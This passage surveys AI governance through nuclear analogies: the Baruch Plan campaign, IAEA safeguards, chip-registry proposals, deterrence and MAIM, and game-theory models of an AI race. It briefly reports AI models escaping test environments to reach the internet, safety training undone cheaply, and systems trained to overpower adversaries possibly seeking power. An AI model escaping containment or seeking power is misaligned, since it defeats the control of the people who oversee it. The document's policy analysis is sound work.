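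The order of the steps would still matter. Suppose the country with the most advanced AI proposed a treaty that began with a census of the world's data centres and let its own companies keep training larger models until the inspectors were satisfied. Its rivals would have to reveal where their chips were and how many they had, while the leader's advantage grew. Wallace's objection would apply almost unchanged. A plan that started with an equal limit on new training runs would require more of the leader at the start, and would probably be easier for the others to accept. The leader would need a way to check the limit from the first day, so the equipment for checking it would have to be ready before the treaty began.

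### The campaign for a Baruch Plan for AI

Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur, founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024. He wants the United States and China to lead a global treaty that would reliably prevent both superintelligence and the serious misuse of AI, and reduce the concentration of power and wealth. The coalition includes more than forty advisers and ten organisations, among them PauseAI Global and a working group of the World Federalist Movement. In an appeal written around the beginning of 2026, Guerreschi said the coalition was spending $7,500 a month and had received $60,000 in total funding.

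Guerreschi lists several better-known people who have spoken favourably of the idea, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who called it "an important avenue to explore", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He makes clear that none of them belongs to the coalition. The list shows that the comparison appeals to people who work on AI, but a favourable remark in an interview does not amount to support for particular treaty terms.

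The name is a slightly odd choice, because the part of the 1946 plan that these supporters seem to want, an international body with power over the most dangerous work, came from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Baruch added penalties that could not be vetoed, a larger role for private companies and the early survey, all of which made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Guerreschi says the coalition will learn from the original plan's mistakes and use a better way of making treaties.

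Guerreschi plans to reach Trump through about a dozen people who might influence him, including Vance, Altman, Elon Musk and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The coalition has written a memorandum of more than 350 pages profiling them. Guerreschi believes that many of them are privately uneasy about a race to superintelligence, and that Trump would like to finish what Truman started. Part of the pitch is that Baruch presented his plan on the day Trump was born.

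Guerreschi concentrates on Trump because he thinks China's leader, Xi Jinping, is already favourable, having repeatedly called for global governance of AI. He may be right, but such statements can prove little. Stalin publicly called for strict international control in October 1946, when his bomb programme was more than a year old. A better test of either government would be whether it agreed to let outsiders count its chips.

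The coalition also relies on public opinion. Guerreschi cites figures showing that 77 per cent of American voters support a strong international treaty on AI. In October 1945, 67 per cent of Americans wanted the great powers and other countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 per cent supported control through the Security Council, which might have had to enforce such an agreement. A poll that asked whether foreign inspectors should be allowed into American data centres might similarly produce a lower figure than 77 per cent.

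When he wrote his appeal, Guerreschi expected Trump and Xi to hold four summits in 2026, beginning in April, and saw them as the best opportunity for a treaty. Truman's government had less than six months between Baruch's speech and the proposals he put to the commission in December, and spent much of that time arguing about the veto. Negotiators on AI would have to settle who may inspect what, and what the leading country gives up first, before a summit could do more than start the process.

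## Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments stopped trying to put the world's uranium mines and atomic plants under one international owner. Countries ran their own plants, and from 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helped them with peaceful uses and checked that they did not divert material to bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made those checks compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, well below the 15 to 25 that President John Kennedy feared in 1963, but writers disagree about how much of this is due to the treaty. Sam Altman and others have called for an IAEA for AI, and some researchers also propose a similar treaty that would cover advanced chips instead of uranium.

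### Eisenhower's offer

President Dwight Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953 that the United States had set off 42 nuclear test explosions since 1945 and that its monopoly had ended several years before. He said other countries would eventually learn what the nuclear powers knew, and he warned that even a vast lead in bombs could not protect a country from a surprise attack.

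In the speech, now known as "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower proposed that the governments most involved, including the Soviet Union, each give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new agency under the United Nations. The agency would store and guard the material, then allocate it for agriculture, medicine and especially electricity in countries short of power. Contributions would be small at first, which Eisenhower considered an advantage because work could begin without "the irritations and mutual suspicions" that attempting worldwide inspection would cause.

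Eisenhower's offer avoided the dispute over inspection that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Each superpower would only have had to deliver an agreed amount of material, without opening its territory or revealing how many bombs it had. This also meant the offer could not stop the arms race, since a country could give the agency a tonne of uranium and keep making bombs from the rest. Eisenhower also acknowledged that the United States had "a great quantitative advantage", so equal contributions would have taken a smaller share of its stockpile than of the Soviet Union's.

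The IAEA opened in 1957, more than a decade after the war. Its statute directed it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it could, that nobody used its help for military purposes. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, by a historian of the agency, points out that countries that write the rules for a technology are also claiming leadership in it.

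The agency never became the large bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described, and its inspections gradually became more important. Governments mostly supplied reactors and fuel to each other directly, and some of these transfers helped countries towards a bomb. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it, in return for a promise of peaceful use. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from that reactor.

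### The treaty's bargain

Governments began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968, and it took effect in 1970. It divides its members by date. Countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The members made four main promises:

- The nuclear-weapon states will not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other countries to make them.
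- The other members will not make or acquire nuclear weapons, and will accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.
- Members may all use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those that can will help the others to do so.
- All members will negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was an unequal bargain. Countries without bombs accepted a ban and inspections at once, while the five nuclear-weapon states kept their bombs and promised only to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline. France and China did not join until 1992.

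The treaty also allows much that the Acheson–Lilienthal Report would have reserved for an international authority. Any member may own a plant that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium, so owning one is not the warning sign it would have been under the report, and inspectors must check what happens to the material. A member can also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, so it could lawfully build its plants and learn to run them before leaving the treaty.

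The treaty also left out Baruch's automatic penalties. If the IAEA's governing board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, the board reports that country to the Security Council, where the veto still applies.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are mostly bookkeeping, with inspectors to check the books. A country tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and how its plants are laid out, and records everything that enters and leaves. For each part of a plant, the agency then works out a balance:

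material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors take their own samples and measurements to check the operator's figures. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record the places where material could leave.

The agency judges a shortfall against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, so a country that lost little in manufacture could make a similar bomb from less than a significant quantity.

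At most reactors, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. Accounting is much harder at a reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium and have to estimate how much is in the tanks and pipes. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about what the Japanese plant at Rokkasho was designed for, a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. An error of that size could make the books show a shortfall when nobody had taken anything, or let them balance when someone had taken enough for ten bombs.

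Inspectors must also avoid accusing honest operators. If the 80 kilograms is a standard deviation, a statistical measure of the typical error, a plant with no diversion would still show a shortfall larger than that about one year in six. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, the agency would have to ignore shortfalls below about 132 kilograms (1.645 × 80). It would then have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion only if about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, were missing.

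More frequent accounts reduce the problem. In one month the plant would handle about 667 kilograms, with an error of 6.7 kilograms, which is less than a significant quantity. But under the same rule on false alarms, the agency would notice the loss of 8 kilograms in a month only about one time in three. An operator who took 2 kilograms a month would have three significant quantities after a year, and no single month would look unusual. Adding the months together helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel out, but not if a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time. So the agency cannot rely on accounts alone at large plants and also needs seals, cameras and on-site inspectors.

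Accounts of nuclear material don't help inspectors find a plant that a country has not declared. Iraq was a treaty member and accepted inspections of its declared sites, but in the 1980s it secretly worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. Inspectors learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge and which most experts considered obsolete. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol, which requires countries that accept it to report more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors wider access, including to some places where they have declared no nuclear material.

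### Who stopped and who went ahead

A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons argues that the nuclear record is less encouraging than it looks. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, published a Russian translation, and Digi24 published a Romanian summary, *„Norocul se poate epuiza”* ("Luck can run out"). The table lists the essay's main cases, its explanations, and the year each country joined the treaty.

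| Country | What happened | Main reason, according to the essay | Joined the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan | Gave up early programmes | American pressure | 1975 and 1970 |
| Sweden and Switzerland | Gave up their plans | Cost | 1970 and 1977 |
| Argentina and Brazil | Gave up their programmes | Return to democracy and a turn to regional cooperation | 1995 and 1998 |
| South Africa | Built six warheads, then dismantled them | End of apartheid and new priorities | 1991 |
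| Libya | Gave up its programme | American and British pressure | 1975 |
| Iraq and Syria | Lost nuclear sites to air strikes | Israeli force | 1969 |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | Built bombs | Determination, and the ability to withstand pressure | Never |
| North Korea | Built bombs | The same | 1985, withdrew in 2003 |

The years in the last column do not closely match the outcomes. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined the treaty after giving up their programmes, while Libya, Iraq and Syria ran secret programmes as members. Only India, Israel and Pakistan fit the simple pattern of members holding back and non-members building weapons.

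Kennedy's figure is also a poor baseline for measuring success. When he spoke in March 1963, four countries had the bomb and he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. He warned that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s if negotiations failed. The difference between 25 and today's nine therefore partly reflects how pessimistic he was or wanted to sound.

### Treaty, pressure, cost and luck

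The *Foreign Affairs* essay attributes the limited spread of nuclear weapons more to the superpowers than to the treaty. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their defence. Washington offered them protection and access to its markets, and threatened to withdraw military support if they continued their nuclear weapons programmes. The treaty could neither offer such benefits nor make such threats. The non-proliferation regime was nearly powerless to stop a government that was determined to have the bomb and could withstand this pressure.

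The cases support this fairly well, but they include only countries that tried to build a bomb. Most of the treaty's members never have, and the cases cannot show how many of them the treaty dissuaded. The number of members does not show this either, because a country that did not want nuclear weapons had little reason to refuse to sign.

Cost explains some countries' decisions about whether to build nuclear weapons, but not the overall pattern. Pakistan and North Korea built them despite being poor. Japan and West Germany did not, although they could have afforded to, because they were under American protection and so had less need of a bomb and more to lose by building one.

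The treaty was probably useful mainly because it made pressure easier to apply. An American president who objected to a South Korean bomb could ask the ally to sign an agreement that most of its neighbours had signed, rather than to give up something other countries were free to have. Inspectors could then check the result. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, while the United States was pressing it to stop. South Africa joined in 1991 but did not reveal until 1993 that it had built bombs. The IAEA then checked its records and sites to confirm that it had dismantled them. A government that gives up its weapons for its own reasons may still need such inspections to convince its neighbours.

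The essay also gives Israeli air power too much credit in Iraq. The 1981 strike destroyed a reactor, but Iraq's secret enrichment work grew afterwards, and safeguards failed to find it. The Gulf War stopped that work, and IAEA inspectors then found and dismantled much of what was left.

Luck matters more in explaining why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The essay describes several occasions during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 when one could easily have been used. American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many nuclear weapons the Soviets had there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. The treaty did not exist yet, so it cannot explain why the crisis ended without nuclear war.

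The small number of nuclear states was also partly luck. No treaty ended apartheid or restored democracy in Argentina and Brazil, and in each case a different government might have kept the nuclear programme. The record is therefore a weak basis for predicting how well a similar regime would control another technology. The treaty had powerful sponsors, covered an expensive weapon and benefited from several political changes, but it still failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

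### Calls for an IAEA for AI

In spring 2023 Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". This international authority would cover only AI projects above some threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect them, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards, and restrict how they released their systems. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea. Others suggested copying the UN's panel on climate science or its civil aviation organisation.

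Klein and Patrick thought the search for a single institution had faded by March 2024. In their view, AI raised too many different problems, for too many kinds of organisation, in too tense a political climate. They expected a "regime complex" instead, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. One might assess the science, another set standards, a third help poorer countries share the benefits, and others deal with security threats. Membership could vary, so a small group of countries could move ahead on one subject while every country took part in another. But gaps could open between the institutions, and governments could take each dispute to whichever body suited them.

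Klein and Patrick contrast this with the idea of a single body like the IAEA, but the IAEA does not govern nuclear technology alone. It inspects under a treaty it does not control and reports to a Security Council it cannot direct, while a separate group of supplier countries decides what to export. A full AI version of the nuclear regime would also need several institutions.

According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Altman still often refers to the IAEA when people ask how to regulate AI, and he supports an independent expert body with broad powers of inspection. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as a guiding example for an international institution, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). That article rejects the non-proliferation model, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology.

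Both men run companies that such an agency would inspect. Their support helps its advocates, but a company can safely support an agency whose powers nobody has defined. The 2023 proposal did not specify which governments would join, what they would gain, or what would happen to a country that refused inspection. Cullen O'Keefe and Haydn Belfield have since tried to answer these questions.

### Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement

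"Chips for Peace", published in 2024 by O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, proposes that the United States and its allies make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use measures such as chip export controls to stop countries outside the agreement from undermining it. Like Eisenhower, O'Keefe would offer other countries help with a valuable technology if they accepted limits on its dangerous uses. But his plan begins with allies, whereas Eisenhower invited his main rival to contribute from the start.

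*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a similar scheme in more detail. Belfield wrote it while at the University of Cambridge and has since moved to Google DeepMind. His International AI Agency would share the IAEA's two aims of spreading the technology's benefits and guarding against its dangers. It would set common safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies met them, and help more countries use AI.

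Belfield would build the agency in five steps. Government institutes would first test new frontier models, then share their methods and results through an international network. Governments would agree on common standards at regular AI summits. The agency would then check whether companies had followed the standards, starting with simple questions such as whether they had published the documents they promised. Inspections of data centres would come last. He points out that the IAEA did not have a model agreement on full inspections until the early 1970s, over a decade after it opened.

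A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to take part. Its members would sell large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found to be following its standards. Belfield expects this to be a strong incentive because chips go out of date quickly. A country could not stockpile enough of them to stay at the frontier for long, so it would have to keep following the standards to keep buying.

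Belfield bases the agreement on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he reads as barring nuclear exports to countries that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. The article is narrower, allowing exports of nuclear material and special equipment to countries without nuclear weapons if the material involved is under safeguards, even if other material in the same country is not. The main supplier countries did not agree until 1992 to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material as a general condition of sale. Belfield's rule is closer to that later one, which came 22 years after the treaty took effect and after India had shown suppliers the risk of selling on easier terms.

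Counting chips should be easier than measuring plutonium in a tank. Belfield would give each advanced chip its own identity number, record every change of owner, and send auditors to check a random sample. If 2 per cent of a country's registered chips had disappeared, an auditor who looked for 150 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one was missing. The auditor would not need to see what the chips were computing. Timing a chip's reply to a coded signal might also show roughly where it was, since a late reply would mean the chip was farther away than its owner claimed.

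Smugglers could keep some chips out of a registry. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, too few for a frontier training run of the usual length but enough to run copies of existing models.

Belfield sees three main drawbacks to the agreement: more reason for countries to smuggle chips or make their own, resentment of a divide between countries with access and those without, and more tension with China. He replies that American export controls already have these effects, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access.

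This reply is weakest on China. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because China objects to the export controls and the United States fears spying. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals who both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections. An agency without China could reassure the allies about each other, but it would have no inspectors in the country whose AI programme worries Washington most.

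The plan also depends on American regulation that has since weakened. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that rules for frontier AI were government policy in the United States. Trump revoked the main executive order in January 2025, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. If the agreement applied its standards to every member, the United States might not qualify for its own chips. It could exempt itself, as the nuclear-weapon states largely did in 1968, but other countries would then have the same complaint about unequal treatment. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. Belfield's plan also requires national rules first, since an agency can harmonise them only where they exist.

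### Three objections and Belfield's replies

Critics of an IAEA for AI object that the main powers understood what nuclear weapons could do in 1957, whereas governments still disagree about what frontier AI might do. Belfield replies that important governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security. He concedes that scientists have not reached a consensus on the risks of future models, but expects tests to help. If government institutes measure how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, officials will have evidence to discuss instead of speculation.

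Tests can settle some disagreements about what a model can do, but officials who accept the same result may still differ on how much risk is worth taking. The *Foreign Affairs* essay also doubts that AI incidents so far will create the kind of lasting public pressure for oversight that Hiroshima did. Companies have reported that their models got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission, but these incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale damage.

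Governments also agreed on less in 1957 than the objection implies. France and China went on to build bombs, and the treaty came eleven years after the agency. The IAEA started with limited safeguards on research and small power reactors, while its members still disagreed about much else. An AI agency could likewise start before governments agreed on the worst risks, if they gave it a modest job.

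Other critics point out that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or lock up. Belfield accepts this about trained models but not about training them. In 2024 he expected that by 2030 the largest training runs could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and draw 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors could find a data centre of that size. He compares training a model to enriching uranium, and wants the agency to focus on that stage, before a finished model exists.

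Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that export controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods, which is a good reason to regulate the hardware. But an agency that regulated hardware would lose much of its control once training ended. Gomes cites research in which fewer than a dozen examples, and less than 20 cents' worth of computing, were enough to undo a model's safety training. He also describes models small enough to run on ordinary computers. He still favours an institution similar to the IAEA, but wants it to work through security features in chips so that it could check how people use models as well as how companies train them.

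Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less attractive if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers could spread training across many small sites. Algorithms are already improving quickly, so the agency would find it steadily harder to keep older capabilities from spreading.

Belfield rejects the remaining objection, that the IAEA has failed and so should not be copied. He says most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations, and notes that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. But he does not discuss Iraq, where the agency missed a large secret programme for years, and membership shows only that countries find the agency useful or harmless.

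North Korea is a fairer example of what the agency can do. In 1992 inspectors analysed samples from a North Korean plant and found signs that it had separated plutonium more often than the government had declared. The agency asked to visit two more sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency reported the country to the Security Council. The inspectors had done their job, but governments could not agree on a response that would stop the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

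An AI agency would probably have less time. Thirteen years passed between the report on North Korea and the country's first nuclear test. A frontier training run takes weeks or months, after which the developer has a finished model that it can copy in hours. An agency that found an illegal run halfway through would have to get governments to act within weeks.

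## Deterrence in place of control

All the plans for international control required rival governments to agree on rules and on how to verify compliance. As the first talks began at the United Nations, the strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) that fear of retaliation could prevent atomic war even without such an agreement. After the Baruch Plan failed, the superpowers came to depend on that fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed something similar for AI, in which states would threaten to sabotage any project that aimed at dominance. Critics doubt that such a standoff would be stable, and some would rather see the United States and China negotiate limits.

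### Brodie and the fear of retaliation

Brodie was a 35-year-old Yale professor working on naval strategy when he read about Hiroshima. Within days he had set that work aside and started a book on the bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*. He edited the book, *The Absolute Weapon*, and wrote two of its chapters. In the better-known chapter, he wrote that the American military had existed mainly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

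Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors, because it worked through surprise and terror. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. A country that destroyed its enemy's cities would gain little if it lost its own a few days later, and even the winner would suffer far more damage than Germany had in defeat. A good chance of retaliation, or just the aggressor's belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack.

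He wanted the United States to keep pursuing international control, and he warned against defence policies that might spoil a real chance of agreement. But control depended on other governments, while a country could prepare to retaliate on its own. He also thought control could be dangerous. The American monopoly would soon end, and he thought a new one could arise only if governments banned the bomb and one of them secretly broke the ban. Nobody could then retaliate against that country. He therefore wanted any ban to come with checks that were almost 100 per cent effective, a standard that no inspection plan of 1946 could meet. Deterrence requires much less verification, because a few hidden bombs make little difference when both sides already have many.

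Brodie thought war was still possible despite the bomb. If the great powers were afraid to fight, an aggressor might blackmail them into giving up weaker countries one at a time, as Hitler had, until war came anyway. Once war started, each side would fear that the other was about to use the bomb, and would be tempted to use its own first.

### Second-strike forces and extra bombs

A country can retaliate only if some of its weapons survive the first attack. Strategists use the term "second-strike force" for weapons that can survive it. Brodie described an early version, with bombs and their carriers spread over many large reservations, stored underground where possible, and linked by their own communications. Its commander could retaliate as soon as he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country, since the attack might already have killed its leaders. This made retaliation more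 likely, but it also meant that one officer's mistake could start an atomic war.

Deterrence depends more on how many missiles would survive an attack than on how many a country has. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each attacking warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If the attacker fires one warhead at each silo, about 200 missiles survive. If it fires two at each, about 40 survive, and if it fires three, about eight do. The attacker has then used 3,000 warheads and could still lose eight cities. If the missiles are instead on submarines that the attacker cannot find, extra warheads do not help.

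Beyond a certain size, a larger arsenal also adds little. In his other chapter, Brodie reasoned that if 2,000 bombs could destroy either country's economy, it would matter little that one had 6,000 and the other 2,000. The United States then had 92 cities with more than 100,000 people, and once an attacker had destroyed those, he expected further bombs to achieve much less. He still expected governments to build more bombs than they needed, because nobody could calculate in advance how many that would be and a bigger stockpile would be politically useful.

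This levelling-off made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits later, since neither had to match the other bomb for bomb. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 they also limited their defences against missiles, because an effective defence would have let its owner attack without fearing retaliation.

AI could upset this balance by finding weapons that now survive because they are hidden. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that advanced AI might locate submarines from faint wakes or tiny changes in water temperature. AI could also help hide them, for example by steering underwater drones that imitate a submarine. According to the essay, any lead in this contest would probably be brief and hard to measure. Governments unsure whether their submarines are safe might build more weapons, but an enemy unsure whether it has found every submarine would also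 have more reason not to attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. He wrote the AI proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It rejects a voluntary halt to AI development because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt, and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. It also rejects an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because satellites could easily spot the site and China would react before the project succeeded.

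Their alternative starts from a superpower's fear that its rival is about to build superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states would have reason to stop the project in either case, so each would threaten to disable it. A government that expected its project to fail before completion would have little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attacker can expect its own destruction.

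States would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, as a last resort, threats against targets unrelated to AI. The three authors think a government could not protect a very large project against all of this. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

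They say that MAIM is already the default and needs no treaty, only governments that recognise their situation. But their account of how to maintain it requires states to know a good deal about each other:

- where the other side's large data centres are, and whether they are training a dangerous new system or running ordinary services
- that the other side is able and willing to interfere, and how it would escalate
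- whether an attack is a limited move against an AI project or the start of a wider war

Governments would also build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and stop smugglers from supplying chips to less predictable groups. Each side could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections from the other. AI systems might eventually do these inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they suggest that shared verification and joint off-switches would make it more stable. Their version of deterrence would therefore need some of the same tools as international control.

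Despite its name, MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. Brodie's version threatened retaliation against a country that used the bomb, but rivals could keep their arsenals. Under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival has the dangerous system, which is closer to attacking a nuclear programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, and recalls that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel attacked Iraq's programme, but the programme continued. These cases suggest that sabotage can delay a determined government, but they are poor evidence that the threat of sabotage will stop a government from trying.

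### Red lines and hidden projects

Deterrence works only if both sides know which action would bring a response. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test on paper filters. Even then, according to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior American officials refused to believe that their monopoly had ended. The essay predicts that there will be no comparable sign when someone first builds superintelligence, and that people may recognise it only gradually.

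Hendrycks and colleagues give most attention to the point at which AI systems do AI research without human help. They expect this to speed up progress greatly, and it could lead to superintelligence. But a company can automate its research a little more each month, and a foreign government watching from outside would see no change on the day humans stopped contributing. They propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate. A rival would then know what will happen if it crosses the line, but not where the line is. They partly acknowledge this difficulty by listing the choice of thresholds among the problems that have no final solution.

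*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on whether states should race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), raises a second problem. Projects will offer fewer obvious targets as algorithms and chips improve and developers learn to spread training across many sites. The paper concludes that deterrence could slow the most advanced work for a time but not stop it permanently. Hidden projects also make mistakes more likely. A government might fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival's most powerful system was being trained there.

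*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes inspection and suggests that AI inspectors would be useful later, when development needs fewer chips or is less concentrated. This is reasonable, but MAIM was supposed to work without waiting for an agreement, and inspection would require states to agree on who could enter which buildings. The threat of sabotage might persuade them to agree, but it might also lead them to hide their projects more carefully.

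### Reasons to strike early

A country with a secure second-strike force can wait, since it can still retaliate after an attack. Waiting is much riskier under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because sabotage may no longer work once a rival has superintelligence, and the rival may strengthen its defences before then. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the pursuit of superintelligence could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes," as some American generals had wanted to do against the Soviet Union.

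To make missile strikes less likely, the three authors want states to get better at disrupting AI projects through cyberattacks. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that such disruption will remain possible. Well-funded projects could use many AI systems to find and repair their own security flaws. Even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have caused severe damage to a chosen target. If cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missiles would be left. A state that expected this would have a reason to use its cyberweapons while they still worked.

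Covert sabotage is also a poor way to send a message. Brodie thought nobody could seriously doubt who had launched an atomic attack, but training runs can fail for ordinary technical reasons. This helps a saboteur stay hidden but weakens the threat. A government might not realise that a rival had punished it for crossing a line, or it might blame a rival for an accidental failure and retaliate.

*Against racing to AGI* points out a further risk. In a long standoff, states would train their AI systems to be good at overpowering an adversary, which might encourage the systems to seek power in general. But a long standoff would also give researchers more time to learn how to control AI. The paper leaves open which effect would be larger.

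### The prisoner's dilemma and chicken

Whether a state should hold back depends partly on what it fears most. Game theorists represent this by scoring each outcome. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is country A's score and the second is B's. The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country's worst result is to hold back while its rival races. It uses the scores from *Against racing to AGI* before the paper adjusts them.

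| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second table shows a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who will swerve. Its scores are the same as in the first table except that the two lowest have changed places, so the worst result is for both to race.

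| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side scores one point more by racing than by holding back, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Appeals for restraint will not change this, so governments have to change the scores, for example with an agreement that lets them detect and punish cheating.

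In chicken, A should do the opposite of what it expects from B. With these scores, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to race. But each side also gains by convincing the other that it will never give way, and if both succeed, they crash. The advice for chicken is therefore to keep talking, leave room to back down, and avoid public promises that make backing down impossible.

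In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth thinks the game of chicken fits AI better than the prisoner's dilemma. He borrows the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can believably threaten to burn them both to death, but each can frighten the other by making an accident more likely. Kluth considers the prisoner's dilemma too optimistic because players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, as he believes the superpowers did. A country that lost a race for lasting dominance might not get another round in which to cooperate.

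Hendrycks and colleagues help to explain why people disagree about whether competition over AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken, though they do not set out either game. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than nuclear war. An official who similarly fears losing to China more than losing control of AI is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one who fears losing control more is playing chicken. Either official might switch from one game to the other after changing their mind about how dangerous AI is.

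*Against racing to AGI* keeps the first table but lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, on the grounds that a lead in AI is unlikely to bring lasting dominance. The paper says that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense, because racing is still better if the rival races and equally good if the rival holds back. A government unsure of its rival would therefore race. The paper makes a better argument outside the table, that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. It also argued in July 2025 that no real race was under way, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems.

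If the score for racing alone fell below 3, the game would become a stag hunt, which Kluth recommends as a better model. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but if one goes off after a rabbit, the other gets nothing. Each hunter has good reason to cooperate as long as they trust the other to cooperate too.

### AI's value and the threat of sabotage

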